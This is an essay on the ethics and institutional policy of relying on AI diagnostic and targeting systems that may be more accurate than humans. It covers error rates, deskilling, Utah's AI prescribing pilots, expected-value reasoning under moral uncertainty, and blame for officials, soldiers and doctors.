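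Running the model in the 2025 version of Microsoft's study cost about 15 cents a case, so refusing to consult one on a difficult diagnosis is hard to defend. The duty is clearest when a doctor can't explain a patient's illness, because such patients are most like the ones in the study and least likely to be healthy people whom a false alarm would harm. But Goh's trial suggests that doctors who only consult a model may ignore it when it is right. Hospitals may have to require more, such as review by an independent second doctor whenever the first doctor and the model disagree, before patients benefit much.

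When a model that predicts deterioration sounds an alarm, staff have a duty to check on the patient, even if most alarms are false, because checking takes little effort. But given the results of Pias and colleagues, they should not be less watchful when no alarm sounds.

Similarly, an officer who has time should consult any targeting program that adds useful information. If the program indicates that a target may be civilian, the officer should usually wait and look again, since a needless delay is normally better than a wrongful death. A result confirming that a target is lawful deserves much less weight until someone has tested the program in similar conditions against people trying to fool it. No public evidence yet supports a duty to let a weapon choose human targets by itself.

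## Whether institutions can be trusted to apply the duty

A defence ministry would have to turn the duty into a standing rule, even if someone showed that an autonomous weapon made fewer wrongful errors than soldiers. Hospitals and regulators would have to do the same for diagnostic programs. Such rules can change how often an army attacks and how many doctors learn to read scans, effects that a comparison of errors per case leaves out.

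### Deaths per strike and deaths in total

People hold back from war partly because they don't want to die, lose relatives or kill anyone. In his UN report, Heyns argued that autonomous weapons weaken all three inhibitions on the side that owns them. Commanders may send robots where they would not send soldiers, and voters with nobody at risk may see war as a matter of money and diplomacy. Total deaths could then rise even if each conflict killed fewer people.

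Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year, killing an average of two civilians per strike, or 200 in total. A new weapon lowers the average to 1.2. That saves 80 people a year if the number of strikes stays the same, but at about 167 strikes a year the total is back to 200. If a weapon cuts deaths per strike by a fraction *r*, the number of strikes can grow by *r*/(1 − *r*) before total deaths return to their original level. It takes 67% more strikes to cancel the 40% cut in this example, and 900% more to cancel a 90% cut. More frequent attacks can therefore easily cancel a modest gain in accuracy, but they would have to become many times more frequent to cancel a very large one.

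AI seems to help armies strike faster and more often. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a British trial of ASGARD, a targeting system meant to cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours or days to minutes. Senior American officials credit AI with much of the pace and scale of the 2026 air campaign against Iran. These systems advise people and are not autonomous weapons, and it is hard to know how many of the strikes on Iran would have happened without them.

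A higher total is not always worse, because some strikes protect people. In 1994 the United States stayed out of Rwanda during the genocide, partly because 18 of its soldiers had died in Somalia the year before. It might have intervened if the risk to its troops had been lower. Heyns's argument therefore works only if many of the additional attacks would be unjustified. That is plausible, but not certain, for attacks on targets that a government would not have risked a pilot to hit.

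Unlike Heyns, Arandjelović predicts in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that these weapons will lead to fewer and less deadly wars. If two powers have them, neither will risk its own people, and a battle between robot armies would achieve little. If only one side has them, the other would be foolish to fight. The stronger state might then occupy the weaker one, but Arandjelović argues that it would have won a war anyway, after many deaths, and that concern for its reputation would often deter it from occupying.

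Both halves of this prediction are doubtful. An army that gains nothing by destroying robots has a reason to attack things its enemy values more, such as power stations and cities. Weaker sides also fight against terrible odds, as the Taliban successfully did against the United States for twenty years. Deterrence works best when governments can tell who is stronger, which is difficult if their strength depends on secret software.

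Heather Roff agrees with Heyns that war becomes more likely as it becomes easier to wage, and adds that rival states will arm themselves in response. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that just war theory already forbids fighting when diplomacy would work, and that nobody who developed firearms proposed them as the answer to every dispute. Phillips also expects the large, stable democracies that can build autonomous weapons to subject them to extensive oversight.

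The first of these replies concerns what governments ought to do, while Roff and Heyns are predicting what they will do. The appeal to oversight is also weak, because Russia has such weapons too, and in democracies much of the pressure for oversight comes from casualties. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue operations in Libya without approval from Congress, partly because it had no ground troops there and Americans faced little danger.

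Some critics think Heyns's worry applies too widely, since smart bombs also make fighting less dangerous and few people want wars to be bloodier. Heyns answers that reducing the danger to soldiers differs from removing it completely, because a side that faces no danger is killing rather than fighting a war. But NATO lost nobody over Kosovo, so armies had come close to that point long before autonomous weapons. A better answer is that the worry is a reason to reject a safer weapon only if the weapon would lead to enough extra attacks to cancel the gain in safety. Body armour is probably acceptable by that test, and some autonomous weapons may be too.

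If an attack will go ahead anyway, none of this gives the commander a reason to choose the weapon that kills more civilians. The total number of civilians killed matters to the ministry deciding whether to buy a thousand of the new weapons. The ministry could protect the gain by tightening the rules on when to attack, for instance by requiring parliament to approve strikes even when no soldier is in danger.

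### Who measures the errors

An institution that applies the duty needs an error rate, and it often gets one from someone who wants the machine to be approved. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a program made by Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it rated the first as higher risk 63% of the time, while Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%.

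Accuracy figures can mislead even when nobody lies. Suppose 20 companies each test a program that is exactly as good as doctors, and each test has a 5% chance of making the program look better by luck. The chance that at least one program looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a company with that result has the most reason to publish.

Medical regulators publish some evidence that outsiders can check. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a program to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist's involvement. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, and the FDA published the results. But the FDA clears most medical AI on the grounds that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is not evidence that the AI outperforms doctors.

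Weapons reviews are further from what the duty requires. Under Article 36 of the treaty that contains the rules on precautions, states must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A weapon can pass that review even if it makes more mistakes than soldiers do. The treaty doesn't make states publish their reviews, and they rarely do.

Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so they are testing it in battle. It adds that security classification and trade secrets can keep even a system's users from learning how it reached its output. The group campaigns against autonomous weapons and wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. But Trabucco and Heller, who favour a duty to use better weapons, also found no systematic comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers.

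Some secrecy is legitimate, because an enemy who knew which disguises work against a weapon would use them. That justifies hiding the weapon's weaknesses from the public, but not from inspectors with security clearance, and it is a poor reason to hide how many civilians the weapon has hit. The records that Heyns wants robots to keep could make inspections easier, but only if the army lets someone independent read them.

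### Losing the people who can check the machine

A rule that favours the machine may also drive out the people who would notice if the machine got worse. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to start by having physicians review the machine's diagnoses. But hospitals would save money only by employing fewer physicians, so each one would have to review more cases. Eventually a physician could do little more than a basic check, while remaining just as liable for mistakes. Students would avoid the specialty, and after a generation few people could do the work unaided.

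Something like this overload may already have happened in war. According to a +972 Magazine investigation cited by Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender program marked, often checking only that the target was male.

Machines also depend on human experts, because a program may need new images labeled with the right answers when a sharper scanner comes out. Froomkin and colleagues fear that nobody will be left to label them. The old program can sometimes supply the labels if enough patients have both kinds of scan. Taking both is easy with photographs of skin, but a second CT scan exposes patients to extra radiation. The problem gets worse if machines also choose treatments, because a program that always recommends the same drug for a cancer produces no evidence about whether radiation would work better.

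Froomkin and colleagues claim only that this could happen, and part of the worry has become outdated since 2019. Microsoft built its diagnostic system on general-purpose language models, which don't need specialists to label thousands of scans for each disease. Doctors' labels also matter less where a biopsy or the patient's later health settles the answer, and most where the official answer is a panel of doctors' opinions, as it often is in radiology. It is also unclear whether students are leaving. Froomkin and colleagues cite a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools in which fear of AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology, but they also cite American figures for 2017–2018 showing the highest share of applicants to the field since 2010.

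The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

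The doctors may have got worse at searching. In an eye-tracking experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues (2022), doctors watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when AI marked suspicious spots, which suggests how this could happen. But the Polish study did not assign patients at random, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period, which covered 1,382 colonoscopies against 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. AI usually raises detection, so something besides skill had probably changed.

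Doctors' loss of skill would do little harm if it mattered only when the AI was unavailable. In the earlier example, doctors missed 8 cancers per 1,000 patients without AI and 5 with it. If relying on AI made them miss 10 when working alone, the AI would have to be unavailable for 60% of patients before the hospital lost its whole gain, since 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. The greater danger is that a faulty update makes the AI worse and no doctor is skilled enough to notice.

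Hospitals can guard against this by having doctors record a diagnosis on a sample of scans before seeing the AI's answer. Patients would still get the benefit of the AI, doctors would stay in practice, and the hospital would learn how often each was right, but it would take up doctors' time. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt that hospitals will use the time AI saves to let doctors spend longer with patients, because it is easier to count patients treated than to measure care. The same incentive would discourage hospitals from paying for this practice, so a regulator would probably have to require it. Froomkin and colleagues consider, among other options, a tax on machine diagnosis to support a corps of expert radiologists.

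### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 an AI from Nolla Health began writing first-time prescriptions for acne in Utah. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. As ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) explains, physicians gradually do less of the checking:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
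|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

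The state has kept control of several decisions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company can propose safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them and publishes the agreement. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The agreements also try to ensure that a company gains nothing by sending fewer difficult cases to a human. Patients can still sue for malpractice.

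The early stages are too small to show much about rare harms. By the same rule of thumb as for weapons tests, 100 patients without a serious adverse event rule out only rates above 3%, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6%. Serious harm from acne creams is presumably much rarer. The agreement test is more demanding, because a system that physicians disagreed with one time in ten would have only about a 6% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100.

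But agreement is not the same as accuracy. A program would score perfectly if it copied its reviewers' mistakes and would lose marks whenever it avoided one. The pilot could show that the AI prescribes much as physicians do, which may be enough to permit its use, but a duty to use it would require evidence that it prescribes better than they do.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained about staged pilots of this kind because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is a real drawback. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contained a mistake that the patient didn't notice, reviewers checking a tenth of the cases would find such a mistake about once every ten months. But continuous review by overloaded physicians might catch little more, and a pilot that never reduced supervision could not show whether less supervision was safe.

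An earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, raised the question of whether the regulator itself deserves trust. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal.

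Utah was relying heavily on Doctronic for its evidence. The state's status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* draws on Doctronic's monthly reports and the company's own analyses of cases where its system and physicians disagreed. Nobody had reported a serious incident, but outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

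The state has since tightened its procedures. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. Doctronic originally had to fill 250 prescriptions in total before its AI could send renewals straight to pharmacists, but now has to fill 250 in each group of medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says it verifies companies' key figures. Its director, Zach Boyd, describes Nolla's monthly reports more loosely in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, saying they include things like patient numbers and "any outcomes they've observed".

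An army could copy Utah's first stage by having people approve every target. The second stage wouldn't work for strikes, because a later review can lead a patient to stop using a cream but can't help someone who has already been killed. An army could instead run the weapon without letting it fire, record what it would have attacked, and compare those targets with the ones soldiers chose. That would supply some of the missing evidence without risking civilians, though enemies would have little reason to try to fool a weapon that wasn't firing.

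### Whether distrust defeats the duty

If the problem is that nobody trusts the figures, the duty is only postponed, because Premise 2 remains unproven until someone independent has checked it. The case for waiting depends on whether the institution would correct its own mistake. Using a machine with a 70% chance of saving 30 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 50 extra deaths a year would save 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 lives a year on average. An institution that knew which was true would use the machine only if it saved lives, which would save 0.7 × 30 = 21 a year on average.

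| Policy | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and never reverse | 60 |
| Test independently for a year, then adopt only if the machine is better | 189 |
| Adopt now and reverse after a year if the machine is worse | 195 |

Waiting for the test leads to 6 more deaths on average if the institution would admit its mistake, but saves 129 lives if it wouldn't. Outsiders rarely know which kind of institution they face, so insisting on the test is usually the better choice. But nobody benefits from waiting if the test never happens. A ministry or hospital that blocks testing therefore can't excuse its failure to use a better machine by saying that nobody has proved it better.

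The duty to use the more accurate decider can fail as a policy if an institution can't be trusted to limit the total harm it causes. Suppose a government would use a more accurate weapon to attack so often that more civilians died, for no comparable benefit. Adopting the weapon would be wrong until something restrained the government, even if the weapon passed another accuracy test. The risk that people will lose their skills is usually a weaker objection, because a hospital can use the machine and also pay to keep its doctors in practice.

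Institutions that rely on human deciders don't automatically deserve more trust. On the day the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the Pentagon announced that the airliner had been descending and had been outside its commercial air corridor. Both statements were false, and data recorded by the ship's Aegis system helped investigators correct them. An army that conceals its machines' mistakes can also conceal its soldiers', and many hospitals don't know how often each of their radiologists is wrong.

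Institutions still have a reason to demand stronger evidence before replacing people than before keeping them, because replacement is harder to reverse. A hospital that delays buying a program can buy it next year, but one that has dismissed its radiologists may need a decade to train new ones. This concern applies much less to consulting the program, since a hospital can stop doing so at any time if its doctors have stayed in practice.

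## Blame and choice when the moral question is itself uncertain

A defence ministry could prove that an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers do and still not know whether letting it choose targets is wrong in itself. Its officials would face moral risk, because their moral view might be mistaken. They would still have to decide whether to use the weapon, and people might later ask whether they deserve blame.

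### Putting numbers on moral doubt

MacIntosh's decider handles uncertainty about outcomes by choosing the action with the highest expected value. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way whenever they can. A person following this method estimates how good or bad an option would be if a given moral view were true, multiplies that by the probability that the view is true, and adds up the results for all the views. The person then chooses the option with the highest total.

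For the choice between a human and a machine, this takes three numbers:

- *d* is the number of wrongful deaths that the machine avoids per decision.
- *p* is the probability that handing over the decision is wrong in itself.
- *w* is how bad that wrong would be, measured in wrongful deaths.

Keeping the human has a moral downside of *d*. Delegating has a downside of *w* if delegation is wrong in itself and none if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that delegation is wrong in itself, the expected downside of delegating is *p* × *w*. Officials should therefore delegate if *d* is greater than *p* × *w*.

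Suppose *d* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.1. The two options are equally bad in expectation when *w* is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, so delegating is better only if each delegated decision would be less than a tenth as bad as a wrongful death. The earlier calculation of what a human decision is worth implicitly assumed that *p* was 1. In the example of 10,000 cases, someone certain that human decisions have moral value should give them up if each is worth less than 0.003 of a death. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that they have such value should give them up if each would be worth less than 0.03 of a death.

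The answer also depends on which acts would be wrong. Perhaps delegation wrongs only the people the machine kills. In the earlier example of 100 lawful targets, the machine killed 101 people, including one civilian, while soldiers killed three civilians. Using the machine avoids two wrongful deaths but may wrong the 101 people it kills. With *p* at 0.1, using the machine is better only if *w* is below 2 / (0.1 × 101), or about 0.2.

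Ted Lockhart adapted decision theory to moral uncertainty in a 2000 book. One of his rules, which Guerrero (2007) quotes in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, is to choose the action most likely to be right. If *p* is 0.1, and saving lives makes delegation right whenever it isn't wrong in itself, delegation has a 90% chance of being right, so under this rule officials should delegate however large *w* is. The rule doesn't require measuring *w*, but it leaves out the stakes. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes someone who is 90% sure that an act is required and that skipping it would be only a minor wrong, but who thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. Many people would think it better not to act, and MacAskill and Ord's rule implies the same if the deep wrong is bad enough. Harman rejects that reasoning too, for reasons that also bear on blame.

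### Where the numbers break down

The most obvious difficulty is that *w* may have no common scale with deaths. Someone who thinks only deaths matter doesn't need *w*, while someone who thinks killing by machine is inherently wrong may deny that any number of deaths is equivalent to it, so neither view provides a way to convert *w* into deaths. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) devotes a chapter to such comparisons between theories. Officials don't always need an exact figure, since they only have to judge whether *w* is above or below *d*/*p*. A hospital might be confident that reading a scan by machine is far less than a tenth as bad as a wrongful death. An army would find it harder to be that confident about a weapon aimed at people.

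A tiny probability of a vast wrong can also dominate the calculation, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that delegation is as bad as 100,000 deaths, *p* × *w* is 0.1, ten times the benefit of 0.01. If the wrong is infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs any number of lives. Heyns held that nothing could justify machine killing if it was inherently wrong. An official who reads him as describing an infinite wrong, and can't completely rule out that he is right, could never delegate. But the official can't completely rule out that refusing the machine is an infinite wrong either. The choice would then depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Capping *w* avoids this, but the official needs a reason for choosing one cap over another.

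Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, concludes that the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty is doomed. That may be too pessimistic, because we can sometimes use the arithmetic to find a good compromise even when *w* is very uncertain. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, uses the example of a doctor with three medicines. Medicine A cures the patient but has an unpleasant side effect. One of B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certainly not the best of the three.

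Harman's example concerns uncertainty about facts, but someone who accepts MacAskill and Ord's approach can reason the same way about morality. If only accuracy matters, the machine alone is best. If human authority matters a great deal, a human should take part in every decision. A second human who breaks ties between the first human and the machine satisfies the claim to human authority with few additional deaths. The table applies *p* = 0.1 to the example of 10,000 cases, treating each error as a death and assuming the tiebreaker fully satisfies the claim.

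| Who decides | Deaths from errors | Total cost if *w* = 0.02 | Total cost if *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Machine alone | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| Second human breaks ties | about 53 | about 53 | about 53 |

Whether the human alone is better than the machine alone depends on *w*. The tiebreaker is better than the human alone whatever *w* is, and better than the machine alone unless *p* × *w* is below about 0.0003. Officials who can't agree on *w* could still agree on the tiebreaker, if it is fast enough to use.

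### Caution when both options kill

Those who distrust such calculations may prefer a rule of caution, such as the one Guerrero defends, called Don't Know, Don't Kill. Under this rule, if someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. In Guerrero's example, Douglas can't work out whether it is wrong to kill a pig for food. He has other food he would enjoy, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks he deserves blame even if pigs turn out not to have significant moral status.

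Nobody doubts the moral status of civilians or patients, so the principle doesn't apply directly. We could imagine a similar principle, Don't Know, Don't Delegate. But Douglas gives up only a taste by being cautious, while a commander who refuses a better machine gives up lives, and saving lives is a reason of substantial moral significance. Guerrero also discusses someone who must kill either a human infant or an organism that might matter as much as an infant or not at all. She should kill the organism, because the infant's status is certain. Avoidable civilian deaths are likewise certainly an evil, while delegation is only possibly one, which suggests that caution favours the machine.

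The comparison is imperfect, though. Killing the organism can't be the worse option, because it matters at most as much as the infant. But delegation could be worse than the deaths it avoids, especially when the machine saves only a hundredth of a life per decision. Caution alone therefore doesn't favour either side.

In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) treats moral risk as a real reason against an act, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Moller imagines a medical dean choosing between plans A and B. All ten members of an ethics committee consider B permissible, but four think A would be a moral catastrophe. The dean picks A because it involves slightly less paperwork. This seems wrong even though most of the committee would allow it, because the dean could have avoided the risk by doing slightly more paperwork.

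Moller thinks the reason to avoid an act that might be wrong depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much the person would give up by avoiding it, and how responsible the person is for facing the choice. Refraining can also be morally risky, so Moller suggests comparing the risks of acting and not acting. He thinks arguments from moral risk work best when nearly all the risk is on one side, as with vegetarianism, since hardly any moral view forbids avoiding meat. They work less well for euthanasia, because refusing it may leave someone to suffer horribly.

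Replacing a human decider is more like euthanasia, since refusing the machine may lead to avoidable deaths. Consulting the machine is more like vegetarianism, because few moral views forbid a doctor or officer to look at the machine's findings unless a patient has refused its use, and failing to look could lead to a death.

In war, a commander in doubt can often hold fire instead of relying on either a human or a machine to choose a target. One of Guerrero's related principles, Don't Know, Don't Shoot, condemns firing into a place that may contain someone with moral status unless a substantial moral reason compels it. The principle applies whether a human or a machine picks the target.

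Suppose a strike by soldiers would wrongly kill 0.03 people on average and a strike by the machine 0.02. With *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, the possible wrong of delegation counts as another 0.02 deaths, which brings the machine's total to 0.04. Sending soldiers is then better than sending the machine. If the strike would save fewer than 0.03 innocent people on average, holding fire is better than either. But if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, and destroying it would save two people on average, holding fire is by far the worst option. Doubts about machines are therefore a reason to send soldiers only when the attack is worth making. A government that started an unjust war has even less excuse for attacking, because by Moller's reasoning people who create their own dilemma must make greater sacrifices to avoid doing wrong.

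Doctors usually have no equivalent of holding fire. If a program detects a tumour that the doctor can't see, sending the patient home without a decision may let the tumour grow. The doctor may be able to order another test, but that takes time and can also cause harm. Unlike a commander, though, a doctor can often ask the person at risk. If a well-informed patient agrees to let the program decide, relying on it is much less likely to wrong her, because she has waived most of the claims that this might violate.

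### Whether a sincere belief excuses

Suppose it is wrong to refuse the better machine. A defence official knows that an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, but sincerely believes that only people may decide to kill. The official keeps the soldiers, and 30 more civilians die. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that moral ignorance, like factual ignorance, excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. Rosen's example is an ancient Hittite lord who kept slaves when, according to Rosen, everyone took slavery for granted and only a moral genius could have seen that it was wrong. On this view, the official is also blameless if they honestly considered the objections and still reached the wrong conclusion.

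Harman disagrees. If a woman gives her sick husband poison, with every reason to believe it is medicine, she is blameless. We can explain this by her not knowing that she is poisoning him, without adding that she doesn't know she is doing wrong. So the example gives us no reason to excuse people who know what they are doing but not that it is wrong. Harman contrasts her with a Mafia member who kills a shop owner for refusing to pay protection money and sincerely thinks he is right to do so. He knows he is killing an innocent person, and he is to blame because he cares too little about that.

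The official also knows the relevant facts. But the Mafia member places little value on the shop owner's life, while the official may refuse the machine out of respect for the people it would kill. If blame depends on caring too little about what really matters, as Harman holds, then how much the official is to blame should depend partly on how many lives the official would give up. An official who insists on a human tiebreaker, which loses about 3 lives in 10,000 decisions, shows much less disregard for life than one who insists on the human alone, which loses 30. By the same standard, if delegation is a grave wrong, someone who delegates in the sincere belief that only the number of deaths matters is also to blame.

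Harman even thinks that a sincere wrongdoer can be worse than a cynical one. A man who campaigns against same-sex marriage out of conviction may deserve more resentment than a strategist who does the same work for money, because the sincere campaigner also holds a demeaning belief about the couples he harms. This is less convincing for weapons, because an official who sincerely believes in human control doesn't demean anyone by believing in it. He seems less bad than a lobbyist who defends human control only to protect a contract for crewed aircraft.

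Guerrero accepts that moral ignorance sometimes excuses people, but thinks it rarely does when much is at stake. How carefully people must examine a moral question depends on what they plan to do. A Hittite who kept slaves should have asked whether slavery was wrong, but one who only wrote a private list of wrongs for his own amusement had no such duty. An official deciding how an army will fight must therefore study the arguments on both sides far more carefully than someone discussing them over dinner. If the official does this and still believes that a substantial moral reason compels the choice, the choice doesn't violate Guerrero's principle. This could excuse both an official who delegates to save lives and one who refuses out of respect.

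Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that taking a moral risk is wrong in itself. A cook who adds syrup from an unmarked bottle that might contain arsenic acts wrongly even if the syrup is harmless. But someone who is nearly sure, and right, that eating meat is permissible does nothing wrong by eating it. Weatherson argues against the principle that it is wrong to choose something that might be wrong when another option is definitely permissible, because it rules out reasonable doubt about hard questions. Suppose you are certain of this principle, nearly certain that eating meat is permissible, and certain that eating vegetables is. You can then deduce that eating meat is wrong for you, so you can't consistently remain nearly certain that it is permissible.

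This argument works against a strict ban on moral risk, but it doesn't refute Moller, who treats moral risk as a reason that others can outweigh. Such a reason doesn't by itself make an act wrong. Weatherson also objects that people who avoid moral risk for its own sake have an unattractive motive, which the philosopher Michael Smith calls moral fetishism. Roughly, they care about not being wrongdoers rather than about the people they affect. That is a fair criticism of an officer who refuses a safer weapon to keep a clear conscience, but not of one who worries that the people killed would be wronged.

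Harman's 2015 paper likewise holds that people should do what morality requires, whatever they believe about it. If so, officials can't work out what they ought to do by comparing *d* with *p* × *w*. They should delegate if delegation is right and refuse if it is wrong. This view is little help to an official who can't tell which is true, though a moral requirement can exist even if people find it hard to recognise. Harman also worries that making right action depend on people's moral beliefs would excuse sincere wrongdoers such as the Mafia member. *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* replies that a theory of moral uncertainty can avoid such results. Such a theory could, for example, use the probability that the evidence supports instead of the person's own confidence. The Mafia member's certainty would then be no excuse, and an official couldn't lower *p* by ignoring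 the arguments against delegation.

### Blame for soldiers, doctors and those above them

Soldiers and doctors rarely choose which machines are available. According to Kutz, traditional just war theorists do not blame soldiers who fight within the laws of war, even if the war is unjust. Similar reasoning could excuse a soldier who obeys a lawful order not to use a targeting program. It wouldn't excuse an officer who is allowed to check a working program and has time, but doesn't. A doctor isn't to blame either when the hospital refuses to buy a better diagnostic tool, though its managers may be.

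Professionals can also be to blame for what they failed to learn. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich, 2023) describes a lifeguard who left her training early to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She missed the lesson on resuscitating infants, and an infant later died because she used the wrong method. A doctor who skips the training on when a diagnostic program fails, and then overrides it at the wrong time, has a similarly poor excuse.

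Someone whose job is to oversee a machine may have little real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten dangerous situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

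Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-action group also chose faster and more accurately, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups. The one-action group did better largely because the AI never blocked the correct action in the first nine situations. If the machine made mistakes, an overseer with a real choice could sometimes prevent harm. The participants were also not professional overseers, and their feeling less responsible does not show that they were less responsible.

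Even so, the experiment illustrates a problem for institutions that want a human to take the blame. An overseer whose only realistic option is to approve has little control over the result, and blaming that person would make them a scapegoat. The hospital or army that designed the arrangement should answer for it instead. Adding a second button isn't enough if pressing it is useless. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which might make overseers feel responsible without giving them any way to prevent harm.

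Commanders have more control. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that they surrender their own judgment if they treat a program's recommendation as binding, but accept avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety" if they knowingly choose a less discriminating human process over a more precise AI. Filler describes both failures as possible cases of dirty hands, the idea that leaders can be justified in causing harm and still bear a moral burden for it.

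Filler is right that refusing the machine doesn't keep a commander innocent. But if every option carries a moral burden, the commander still needs a way to choose between them, and a commander who chooses the better option may bear that burden without deserving blame. Filler's example also leaves some doubt about accuracy, since its AI is "less proven" and the human process is more predictable. If everyone agrees on the accuracy figures, predictability is a much weaker reason to refuse the machine.

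Commanders may have to answer for a result even when they don't deserve blame for it. Filler points out that a US Navy captain is responsible for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar standard, called strict moral answerability, for people who set an AI agent's rules before it acts. They must account for what the agent does, whether or not they were at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper's main example is an assistant that handles a researcher's correspondence, but the standard also suits a commander who sets a weapon's limits. It would be just as reasonable to expect a hospital board that bans a more accurate program to explain the ban to the patients whose cancers its doctors miss.

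Legislators affect the most people and have the most time to think, so by Guerrero's standard they have a much heavier duty to investigate than an officer making one decision. But banning the machine also carries moral risk. Weatherson, crediting Moller, makes this point about laws against meat or abortion, which might restrict people's liberty without sufficient reason. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly lead to more civilian deaths, while permitting them might result in a grave wrong. Legislators could reduce both risks by banning only weapons aimed at people, where the possible wrong is greatest, and by requiring a new vote once better evidence is available.
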